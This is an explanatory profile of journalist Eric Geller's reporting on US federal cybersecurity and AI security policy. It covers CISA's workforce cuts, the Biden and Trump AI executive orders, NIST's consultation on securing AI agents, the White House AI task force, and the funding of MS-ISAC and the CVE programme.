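# Eric Geller's reporting on cybersecurity and AI policy in Washington

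## Who is Eric Geller, and what did he cover before 2025?

Eric Geller is an American journalist who reports on federal cybersecurity policy from Washington. Since April 2025 he has been a senior reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, an online trade publication for people who protect the computers of companies and governments. His beat there also includes the government's response to artificial intelligence, its often tense dealings with business, and critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, hospital and telecommunications systems whose failure would endanger the public.

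Geller covered computer security before he covered AI. His short biographies at two earlier employers, Politico and the Daily Dot, don't mention AI. The Daily Dot biography lists his subjects as cybersecurity, surveillance, encryption and privacy.

### Career

Geller grew up just outside Washington and graduated from Kenyon College in 2014 with a degree in political science. He spent the next two years as a morning editor and political reporter at the Daily Dot, a news site about life online. According to his Politico biography, which the public broadcaster WPR reprints, he covered technology policy there and "soon grew to realize that cyber was his passion".

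In June 2016 Geller moved to Politico to write for Politico Pro, its subscription service for policy professionals. He covered the White House and the Justice, State and Commerce Departments. According to a speaker's note from IGF-USA, an internet governance conference, he was still at Politico in 2022 and by then also covered the Department of Homeland Security, election security, corporate data breaches and malware outbreaks.

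Geller next covered cybersecurity as a senior reporter at The Messenger, a general news site that opened in May 2023 and closed in January 2024. He then freelanced for about a year, until Cybersecurity Dive hired him. *Cybersecurity Dive hires Geller as senior reporter* (Roush, 2025) gives his start date as 21 April 2025. He has also written features for Wired, The Wall Street Journal, The Cipher Brief and The Record, a news site owned by the security company Recorded Future. The Record's note under his work still calls him a freelance journalist, which was right in 2024 but is now out of date.

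By the end of October 2026, Cybersecurity Dive's page for Geller listed 396 articles, about five a week since he started. Most pieces written at that pace are short accounts of a single event, document or study, and are best read that way.

### What a cybersecurity policy reporter does

Geller contributed to Morning Cybersecurity, Politico's daily cybersecurity newsletter, but did not lead it. Starks (2019) has the byline on one issue, *DHS highlights progress on DNS tampering prevention efforts*, which credits "help from" Geller and another reporter, Martin Matishak, but does not specify who wrote which item.

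The newsletter's lead item is about the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a web address into the numerical address a computer needs. Attackers had been tampering with its entries to redirect or intercept web traffic and email. On 22 January 2019 the government ordered its civilian agencies to take four protective steps within ten business days. Three weeks later, the newsletter reported that the agencies were about 75 percent finished. Chris Krebs, the official in charge, blamed part of the delay on that winter's government shutdown. The hardest step was adding a stronger login check to the accounts that control the entries, because many agencies had handed those accounts to outside contractors whose systems could not support one.

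A general newspaper would more likely have covered only the attacks. Much of a policy reporter's job is checking how far an order has been carried out and what is delaying it. The rest of the issue covers Congress in the same way, with two Senate hearings, a dispute over an election bill, and a spending package that appeared to cut the cyber agency's budget because it moved one office to another part of the department.

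Readers of such a newsletter already know the acronyms and may have money or a job that depends on the details. Politico sent the issue to Pro subscribers at 6 a.m. and to everyone else at 10, and subscribers were paying partly for that head start. Cybersecurity Dive serves a similar audience more cheaply. It belongs to Informa TechTarget, a business publisher that also owns CIO Dive and Dark Reading. Geller's headlines there in October 2026 covered topics including the cost of cyber insurance claims, a flaw in the programming platform GitLab and the top conferences to attend in 2027. This kind of writing is less helpful to newcomers, because it can report a missed deadline or a vacant post without explaining why either matters. It also tends to present policy from the viewpoint of the companies subject to it.

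### Three agencies

Three federal bodies turn up in his reporting again and again.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure. It was created in 2018, and the January 2019 order was its first emergency directive. Such directives bind only civilian federal agencies, though others may choose to follow them, as Krebs said one large metropolitan area planned to do. CISA relies mostly on advice and persuasion with private companies, so its staff and standing are important. Both had shrunk by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

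The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. In *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*, Geller (2026) reported on 23 November that the intelligence chief had also become acting head of the office. The White House had earlier picked Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to run it temporarily, and now wanted the Senate to confirm her to the permanent post.

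The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance, including for AI. It is not a regulator, and much of what it writes is voluntary until someone with power over money or law requires it. President Biden tried to impose such a requirement in his last cybersecurity order, in January 2025. Software companies that sell to the government would have to prove that they build their products securely, and NIST would develop the standards for checking that proof, according to WKAR's *Biden issues an 11th hour executive order aimed at strengthening U.S. cybersecurity* (2025). CISA would also gain responsibilities.

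### The 2023 order on AI

The Biden administration's main attempt to govern AI was an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that a later president can withdraw. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, describes AI in its opening section as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and national security risks among the perils.

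The order's strictest requirement applied to companies building the most powerful models. According to *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), large developers and cloud providers had to share their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set a better criterion, this requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold above the models then in use. Companies also had to report how they protected certain large models from theft or tampering, and the location and power of their largest computing clusters.

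That last requirement drew an objection on security grounds. Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) warned that the government would be assembling databases that foreign spies would badly want, and advised it to plan on the assumption that they would get in. This is a serious objection to how much the government collects and how it stores it, but officials still had reason to know what the developers' tests had found.

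NIST was responsible for writing guidelines for developing and testing AI safely, including for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, through which the administration planned to check that leading models did not pose excessive risks to society.

President Biden's AI order gave Homeland Security what the legal blog Just Security called an "extensive to-do list", according to ABA Journal's *Biden's executive order on AI has 'extensive to-do list' for Homeland Security*. The department had to set up an AI safety and security board and assess how AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to breakdowns and cyberattacks. CISA worked on the assessment with the agencies that oversee each sector, and in April 2024 it published guidelines based on the results. According to Paganini (2024), in *CISA guidelines to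 protect critical infrastructure against AI-based threats*, they sort the dangers into three groups: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how an AI system is designed or deployed. A water utility can suffer the first without owning any AI, while the other two arise only once it has installed some.

On 13 June 2024, CISA ran the government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through an imagined emergency. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page also describes a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

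Donald Trump had promised during the campaign to rescind Biden's AI order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was one of nearly 80 Biden orders he rescinded that day. Agencies had already carried out much of it, Axios noted, but developers no longer had to share safety results, and the new administration offered no replacement at the time. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) notes that Trump left in place a separate Biden order, then only days old, on energy for AI data centres.

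### Freelance reporting at the end of the Biden years

Geller spent the last months of that administration as a freelancer and wrote two features for The Record about who pays for bad security. One covered the more immediate problem of funding for state and local governments. Congress had created a cybersecurity grant programme for them in 2021, as part of that year's infrastructure bill, and by December 2024 the recipients were worried that the money would stop. The Record quoted Connecticut's emergency management director, William Turner, as saying that people there were "chomping at the bit" for the funds and that the work was only just getting off the ground.

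The other feature, *The struggle for software liability*, published by The Record in October 2024, is longer and shows more of how Geller works. It is about why software companies almost never pay for the damage their faulty code does, and it does not mention AI. Nearly every software licence has a clause that shields the seller. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of lawmakers and outside experts that Congress had set up to rethink national cyber policy, recommended making companies liable, but the idea was not adopted. Geller writes in his first paragraph that virtually all of the commission's proposals are in force, with liability the "one glaring exception". In his second, he writes that roughly 80 percent of the 82 proposals were adopted, which leaves about sixteen that were not, with liability the most conspicuous.

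The hard part, he writes, is setting the standard of care, which is how secure a product must be before its maker is safe from a lawsuit. Juries could decide case by case, as they do for other goods. The law could instead offer a safe harbour, which protects companies from suits if they meet set conditions. The commission's version would have protected firms that patch the flaws they know about. Jim Dempsey of Stanford University objected that this excuses a company for flaws it never looked for and should have avoided, while carmakers are not excused for theirs. Another proposal would have set a deadline for adopting practices that remove whole classes of flaw, and made companies that missed it liable. Congress would probably also have to declare software a product, since the industry treats it as a service.

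Henry Young of BSA, the software industry's trade group, told Geller that companies worrying about lawsuits would have less time for more valuable work. The industry also argued that phishing does more harm than bad code, that it is unfair to punish a company for what criminals do on purpose, and that customers can already bargain for better terms or go elsewhere. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, answered that carmakers had survived regulation. Other experts doubted that most customers have the knowledge or leverage to bargain.

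Geller presents both sides' arguments but does not stay neutral. After setting out the industry's case that the market works and the experts' dismissal of it, he writes in his own voice that the Biden administration was "recognizing these market failures", which accepts the critics' side of a point his sources were still disputing. His sources lean the same way, since three of the five people he quotes from named interviews are outside experts who want companies held to account, while one speaks for the industry and one for the government. The headline's "very, very, very hard problem", however, is Dempsey's phrase. This leaning doesn't make the reporting unreliable, and a newsletter at Lawfare, a site on national security law, recommended the feature as "a good article", but a reader should check whether each judgement is Geller's or a source's.

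Nick Leiserson spoke for the government in the piece. He was an assistant director at ONCD, which had been studying the question for the White House. The office had held a symposium with legal scholars that April and met BSA's members a few weeks later. The scholars favoured letting injured customers sue. Officials were leaning towards regulation, at least for setting the standard of care, and Sharma feared that so much contact with the companies would let them write the rules. Leiserson would not predict what would happen next. ONCD expected to finish its consultations by the end of March 2025, ten weeks after Biden was due to leave office.

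## What has he reported about the Trump administration's AI security policy?

When Geller joined Cybersecurity Dive in April 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order but had not yet replaced it with his own policy. The first major part of that policy appeared in July, and more followed through the autumn of 2026. Cybersecurity Dive's articles on the subject, which falls within Geller's beat, describe the commitments in each document and often raise doubts about whether the agencies named have enough staff to carry them out.

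### The 2025 action plan

The administration published its AI action plan on 23 July 2025. The 28-page document covers innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, but Cybersecurity Dive focused on the security proposals.

One proposal was for a new information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, for AI. Existing ISACs let organizations in a single sector, such as banking, exchange warnings about threats. The AI center would be the first not tied to a sector, and the Department of Homeland Security would run it. The department would also write guidance for companies on fixing flaws in their AI systems and countering hackers who use AI.

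NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute, would do the testing. It would work with developers to check the most advanced models, known as "frontier" models, for national security risks such as new kinds of cyberattack or help with building weapons of mass destruction. It would also examine foreign AI systems for back doors. Trump's plan relied on partnership with large developers, whereas Biden's order had required them to hand over their test results.

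CyberScoop, a rival trade site, gave the same account of the proposed centre. It also quoted a passage saying that AI used in safety-critical or homeland security work should raise an alert when someone may be tampering with it, for example by corrupting the data it learns from (data poisoning).

The plan argues for light regulation on the grounds that the United States is in a race. In his preface, Trump calls American technological dominance "a national security imperative", and the plan proposes removing "red tape and onerous regulation", partly by withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules. It also tells NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

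Geller's Cybersecurity Dive article quoted only the plan and its preface. Near the end he raised doubts, mostly in his own voice. He wrote that it "remains unclear" how well agencies could carry out the plan after a "chaotic and wide-ranging workforce purge". He noted that CAISI had struggled as NIST lost researchers, and that layoffs at CISA could make an AI information-sharing group (AI ISAC) harder to manage. He attributed a similar point about the State Department's technology diplomats to unnamed experts. The concern is reasonable, because nearly every security proposal in the plan needs specialists, but the article gives no staffing figures that would show how large the problem is. In March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive was still describing the AI ISAC as something Trump had proposed.

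### The March 2026 strategy

By early 2026, the official most closely identified with the policy was Sean Cairncross, a former Republican political operative who had led ONCD since August 2025. In February he said his office was writing an AI security policy framework, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). He also said the overdue national cybersecurity strategy would come "sooner rather than later".

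The strategy came out late on Friday 6 March. The headline on Geller's article said that it "makes promises but lacks details". According to Cybersecurity Dive, the document's seven pages (four and a cover letter, by another count) do not explain how the government will carry out the strategy's six pillars, which are deterring attackers, lighter regulation, federal networks, critical infrastructure, new technologies and the workforce.

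The government promised to use "AI-enabled cyber tools to detect, divert, and deceive threat actors" and to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI", which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In the section on regulation, it argues that defence should not become "a costly checklist" that slows a company's response to an attack. Such delays matter during an incident, when the people filling in the forms may be the ones trying to get the intruder out. Geller again quotes nobody outside the document, and again he himself questions whether a shrunken CISA could lead the work on infrastructure.

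Outside experts largely agreed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, liked the strategy's assertive tone, but its *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* calls it "more a statement of goals than a strategy" and notes that it does not match resources to those goals. A harsher critic told CyberScoop that the strategy lacked "even the most basic blueprint".

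CSIS also reported that an implementation plan existed but was still under embargo. The headline was therefore right about the document, but the administration may have already worked out the details. Congressional staff were still waiting for those details on 15 April, when Cairncross said he expected further executive orders to be part of the implementation (CyberScoop, 2026).

Cybersecurity Dive's account is less convincing on the smaller point that the cybercrime order Trump signed the same day was part of the strategy's effort against criminals. CyberScoop found little overlap between the two documents and only one mention of cybercrime in the strategy.

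About two weeks later, Cairncross explained his thinking more fully at an event held by the McCrary Institute, which studies infrastructure security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he wanted companies to see security as "a fundamental piece" of their ability to expand AI quickly, not as a barrier to innovation. He framed this as a matter of competition with China. Chinese equipment might cost less, he said, but "the cheap stuff comes with a giant back-end bill", and Washington was trying to persuade undecided countries to buy American.

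Geller infers in the article that some officials think security can be a selling point. If they are right, the case for regulation is weaker, because companies would have a commercial reason to build secure AI without being required to. But several sources in his earlier feature on software liability doubted that most customers could judge a product's security or bargain over it.

### Should standards for AI agents stay voluntary?

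The most detailed argument over voluntary measures in the site's coverage concerns AI agents. On 8 January 2026, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026)|

CAISI asked the public how developers and their customers should protect AI agents from tampering and misuse. It also asked about the risks specific to agents, the technical controls available and how well people can detect incidents involving agents, according to CIO Dive, a sister publication of Cybersecurity Dive. Many companies had adopted agents without understanding their weaknesses, according to the article, which described the danger as greatest in infrastructure networks that control machinery.

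The comment period closed on 9 March, three days after the administration promised in its strategy to promote the same technology. More than 930 organisations and individuals replied. Cybersecurity Dive quoted three submissions, all from trade groups. One was from BSA, which represents software companies, one was from TechNet, which represents the wider technology industry, and one was a joint submission from the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute. The article is therefore a good guide to what large companies wanted but not to the range of replies.

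BSA explained why ordinary security rules don't work well for AI agents. An agent can take actions with real-world effects, so someone has to oversee it. It moves between tools, which makes a fixed policy hard to enforce. It retains information over time, so a hacker who poisons its sources may be able to hijack it later. It may also respond differently to the same situation, so controls written as simple rules fail. BSA advised companies to keep track of every agent and its permissions, check where its code came from, and monitor it as it works.

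None of the groups denied the risks. TechNet warned that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knew which worked best, and the banking groups asked for "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance with practical examples. They also wanted government help with problems that developers had not solved, such as verifying an agent's identity.

TechNet's warning is somewhat persuasive in a field this young, but its comparison to aviation is weaker. TechNet praised aviation regulators for setting the results an aircraft must achieve and leaving the design to the manufacturer. Those standards are mandatory, so the comparison supports flexible rules but does little to support having no rules.

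In another submission, two industry coalitions argued that standards "must be developed early" and revised often because governance will struggle to keep up with agents, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. This is compatible with TechNet's position as long as the early standards are voluntary. The groups were defending an approach that the government had already chosen, since NIST's programme on agents was to produce voluntary, industry-led guidelines, as the National Law Review explained.

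### The executive order of June 2026

That spring the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden software flaws on its own. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order in response to the danger from such models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order "a marked change from his largely hands-off approach to AI".

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order's official text, sets up a voluntary framework that developers can decline at any stage. Agencies first design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the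 model to other "trusted partners". The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners, so that defenders of critical infrastructure get early access.

The order makes firmer demands of the agencies. Within 30 days, CISA had to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones found and decide which to patch first. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

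Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, summarises these provisions accurately but overstates one by saying that the order "prohibits" mandatory licensing. The order provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises such licensing. Congress could still require licences, as could a later president with the legal power to do so.

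Trump had cancelled an earlier version more than a week before, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes that version as stricter. LaCasse, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found the two versions nearly identical except that the draft asked for 90 days of access. Submission was voluntary in the draft too, so on LaCasse's account the president's objection shortened developers' wait but did not free them from a legal duty.

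The administration defended its policy by arguing that speed is itself a form of protection. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the goal as rapidly getting "the best and safest tech" into use to defeat threats. Cairncross told CyberScoop that the order tried to balance security with responsible use and mutual benefit without becoming regulation. The argument for speed has some merit, since a hospital that gets a powerful model late also finds its own security flaws late. But the framework depends on developers who already want to cooperate, and gives the government no leverage over those that don't. In an assessment published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Matthew Ferren, a fellow there, judged the order a good start that needed more robust policy behind it.

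Geller later placed the order in the same sequence of events. In November, Geller (2026) wrote in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross had helped the administration "reevaluate its AI security agenda" after powerful new models appeared. Starks (2026) reported in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that Cairncross had made a similar point on 29 September, when he told a telecommunications industry event that the "Mythos moment" had "crystallized" the administration's work.

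### The Super Intelligence Force

Starks, a former Politico colleague of Geller's who now writes for CyberScoop, reported that Cairncross thought the effort to get AI models into critical infrastructure was "functioning well". Cairncross also urged chief executives to find out which agents were running on their systems and what each was allowed to access. He then left for a White House lunch where Trump and the heads of AI companies were expected to discuss regulation. The executives had been talking about binding guardrails, and some lawmakers had proposed stricter rules, while Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred voluntary measures.

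The next day, Geller (2026) covered a different part of Cairncross's agenda in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*. He reported Cairncross's argument that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans. In March, Cairncross had insisted that he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns, and that the government would conduct such operations itself. The phrase "hacking program" in the headline suggests a change of position, but the summary beneath it mentions only helping to deter crime, which could include the information sharing he had described in the spring.

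On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, explained that the name uses the president's preferred term for AI. The force was to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, named the intelligence director, Clayton, as the senior figure on AI.

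Geller's headline presented the problems of expertise and partnership as fact, and the line below it described CISA as "nowhere to be seen". Four weeks later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) attributed to experts the warning that the force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. That article's headline calls the agency "conspicuously missing". A photo caption's claim is narrower: CISA had no place in public discussions of the force, which leaves open the possibility of a role behind the scenes.

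The June order had put CISA in charge of helping hospitals, banks and utilities, and had given it a part in both the clearinghouse and the frontier model framework. That makes its omission from the White House's announcement four months later more striking, because the new body was meant to deal with the same kinds of organisation and CISA knew them best. The choice of leaders still has some logic. The intelligence director oversees agencies that handle classified threats, and the FTC, unlike CISA, can take companies to court.

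According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the task force's job was to carry out an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six leading AI developers, and Clayton could let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. That would extend the voluntary approach by having companies police one another.

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The June order contains no comparable warning to developers.

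By November the task force was also discussing how to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The law that supports the sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire the following month. The administration had also delayed a rule, required by Congress, that would make infrastructure companies in every sector report cyber incidents, as Cybersecurity Dive had noted in its March article on the strategy.

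### Cairncross's departure

On 19 November Geller reported that Cairncross was leaving the government after about fifteen months in the post. Geller credited him with overseeing the cybersecurity strategy and starting pilot programmes to protect water systems, among other work. According to the article's summary, Cairncross had been a close ally of the president but "lost favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security". His public remarks from March to September reveal little about the dispute, because he defended the administration's approach throughout. Geller judged that the departure added "a fresh element of uncertainty" to federal cybersecurity policy.

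Within days the White House decided to nominate Kirsten Davies, its first choice for acting director, for the permanent job instead. Geller attributed the change to the support Davies had received after the first announcement, citing a White House official who asked for anonymity to discuss internal deliberations. That explanation makes both Davies and the White House look good, and it rests on one unnamed source. Geller also explained that the White House needed a different acting director because a nominee cannot legally hold the same job in an acting capacity, which is easier to check. Clayton, the acting director, now runs ONCD as well as the intelligence community and the AI task force.

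## What has he reported about the agencies that must carry out the policy?

CISA had lost about a third of its staff by the time Trump's June 2026 order on AI gave the agency much of the practical work. Geller had been covering the losses for a year, and they are the basis for the doubts about CISA in his articles on AI policy.

### Staff and budget

The cuts began in February 2025, when CISA fired more than 130 employees who were still on probation. In March a judge ordered the administration to reinstate them. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, the agency posted a notice on its homepage saying it would rehire them and immediately put them on leave. A month later, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people.

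Geller's *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (2025), published on 4 June, put the actual losses at about 1,000. His source for the total was one unnamed CISA employee, who said that the agency was "down to around 2,200". The figure included buyouts, early retirements and layoffs but not contractors. Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025) had given the same total a day earlier, citing a former government official. Both sources could have been repeating the same internal count, so the Axios report may not be independent confirmation.

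Politicians still use the estimate. A year later, *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) put the loss at nearly one-third. Geller (2026) reported in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* that five members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to look into the cuts in August 2026 because lawmakers did not know enough about them.

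Geller noted in June 2025 that the departures nearly equalled the number of jobs Trump's 2026 budget proposed to cut. The agency had shrunk further than that comparison suggests. The budget would have cut CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649, according to MeriTalk, a government technology site, and the agency already had about 450 fewer people than the lower figure. MeriTalk gives the proposed funding cut as $420 million, while TechTarget, in a summary of Geller's story, gives $495 million.

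According to TechTarget's summary, some of the losses were among CISA's cybersecurity advisers, the field staff who help organisations use federal services. Their number had dropped from 164 to about 97. A rural hospital seeking the help promised in the 2026 order would probably have dealt with one of these advisers.

The administration's official reason for shrinking CISA was to return the agency to its core duties. Its executive director, Bridget Bean, said in May 2025 that it was "doubling down" on its legal mission, according to SiliconANGLE's *Most of CISA's senior leaders are leaving the agency* (2025). That article credited Cybersecurity Dive with finding the departures in an internal memo. The other reason is political. Temple-Raston and Smalley reported that the White House was still angry about what it saw as CISA's part in suppressing conservative views. A source familiar with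 Trump's thinking told Axios that the agency's name reminded him of Chris Krebs, its former director, vouching for the security of the 2020 election.

CISA's cuts went much further than necessary if the aim was only to end work on elections and misinformation. The agency laid off election staff but also cut contracts for finding intruders in networks, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). Replacing specialists is slow because private companies usually pay more.

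Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported that by September 2026 the agency was preparing to hire roughly 250 people, about a quarter of the number it had lost by June 2025. Days later, the acting director, Nick Andersen, said he wanted people who could "pivot from day to day". Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, linked this preference to limited resources. Generalists make sense for a small staff, although sectors such as water and health care use very different equipment.

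The new recruits may not stay long. Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million, which could require 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026).

### The search for a director

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. In March 2025, Trump first nominated Sean Plankey, who had worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council and the Energy Department. A Senate committee approved him 9 to 6 that July, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Renominates Sean Plankey for CISA Chief*, but senators from both parties then blocked him with holds, which let a single senator delay a nomination.

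The holds mostly concerned issues unrelated to Plankey. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, objected to the Coast Guard reducing a contract with a shipbuilder in his state. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted CISA to release a 2022 report on weaknesses in American telephone networks. In *Objection to Proceeding to the Nomination of Sean Plankey*, Wyden said that the report was unclassified and that his staff could read it only at CISA's office.

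In March 2026, Geller reported in Cybersecurity Dive that security personnel had escorted Plankey, who was advising on the Coast Guard, out of a Homeland Security building. CBS News had the story first, and Geller confirmed it with one unnamed person. Plankey said he had left to concentrate on his nomination as CISA director. The unnamed source said Plankey had been "ruffling feathers" inside the agency before the Senate had confirmed him, and predicted that he would never become director.

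That prediction came true in April, when Plankey withdrew. This doesn't prove the rest of the account, whose source plainly thought Plankey should go. The withdrawal is much easier to check, because Cybersecurity Dive confirmed it with four unnamed people and The New York Times published Plankey's letter.

On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer at the data analytics company Palantir, to lead CISA. Geller (2026), in *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA*, wrote that LoSapio had no significant management background and appeared never to have worked in government. He linked to LoSapio's LinkedIn profile, and a lack of government work is a sensible inference from a CV. The claim about management is more debatable, since Geller also reported that LoSapio led Palantir's network security team for seven years.

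Senators questioned LoSapio ten days later. In *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, Geller (2026) reported that LoSapio gave only "high-level answers" about how he would restore the agency, and that the nominee denied that anyone had attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. "Ducks" in the title implies evasion, but "high-level answers" could also describe a nominee who did not yet know the agency well.

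Andersen, meanwhile, has been setting CISA's direction. In October, the agency published a four-year strategy, which Geller (2026) called ambitious and optimistic in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*. A week later, Andersen sent senior staff a memo, obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, on their goals for the 2027 fiscal year. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* that the main aims were to disrupt major threats, reduce weaknesses shared by many systems, and study how one kind of infrastructure depends on another, as when a power cut stops water pumps.

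The memo is probably the better guide to what staff will do, because Andersen wrote it to instruct them, while the strategy is also meant to impress outsiders. The strategy is easier to check, since anyone can read it on CISA's website. A new director could still change the plans in both documents.

### The Multi-State ISAC

CISA has also withdrawn from services that it paid other organisations to run. Since 2004, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), part of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, has warned state and local governments about attacks and helped them respond. Federal money, most recently $48.5 million a year, had let it offer free membership to towns that could not afford a security company.

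The administration withdrew the money in stages, ending about $1 million for election security in February 2025 and cutting another $10 million in March. StateScoop's *MS-ISAC loses federal support for threat intelligence, incident response* credits Geller, then a freelancer, with breaking the news of the March cut. The remaining funding expired on 30 September.

CISA told StateScoop that the March cut would save money, remove redundant services and let it concentrate on critical work. In September it described the end of the agreement as planned, said the change would strengthen "accountability" and shared responsibility, and offered local governments grants, free tools and expert advice. It is fair to argue that states should pay for their own protection, but the claim of redundancy is harder to defend. Robert Beach, a Florida city official on the centre's executive committee, told Cybersecurity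 Dive that the centre supplied more than 90 percent of the state and local threat intelligence that CISA distributes. Beach has an interest in the outcome, but if his figure is roughly right, CISA was cutting off one of its main sources.

An unnamed CISA employee told the publication that the agency had "nothing new" to replace the lost services and was steering local governments towards federal grants in the meantime. Geller's sources had worried about the future of the same grant programme in December 2024. Since August 2025, recipients could not spend the money on MS-ISAC membership.

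Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reported that the centre's membership fell from 18,574 on the day the funding ended to 5,618 by mid-June 2026. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies left with it. Kentucky left after reviewing its membership and deciding that it was not an effective use of money. That decision weakens the publication's earlier statement that members "universally" rejected the charge of redundancy.

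The centre's own threat intelligence seems to have suffered less. John Gilligan, who runs the Center for Internet Security, said its quality was as good as before, and it still had data from about 400,000 protected devices. In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the organisation credits automation and new sources of data. It now sells memberships, so it has a reason to sound confident. Even if the quality has held up, the towns that left no longer receive the warnings.

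At a House hearing, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that the government had "dramatically pulled back" just as threats were about to accelerate. Warner has drafted a bill to restore the funding.

### The CVE Program

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each confirmed software flaw a number, so that the researcher who found it, the company that must fix it and the hospital that must install the fix all know which flaw a warning refers to. A network of organisations checks reports of flaws and assigns the numbers. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the programme with federal money.

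In April 2025 MITRE's contract for the CVE programme came within hours of lapsing, and the programme's board had no warning. CISA's *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* blamed "a contract administration issue" and denied any shortage of funds. MITRE gave a slightly different explanation, saying it had "identified incremental funding", according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Both may be true, since money can exist without reaching a contractor in time.

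Geller returned to the subject in March 2026, after AI had made the work harder. The headline in Cybersecurity Dive described the programme as "teetering on the brink". In the article, he attributes that warning to Katie Noble, a board member who also runs product security response at Intel. She said the programme could collapse or become irrelevant unless it changed, and that with its current pace and tools "we're just gonna be left in the dust".

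Madison Ficorilli, a security manager at the code-sharing site GitHub, said GitHub had received 224 percent more reports of flaws in the previous 90 days than in the 90 days before. This is one company's count over a short period, and some of the reports may be wrong. Ficorilli said their quality had become a "huge concern". Even bad reports add to the burden, because someone has to read them before rejecting them.

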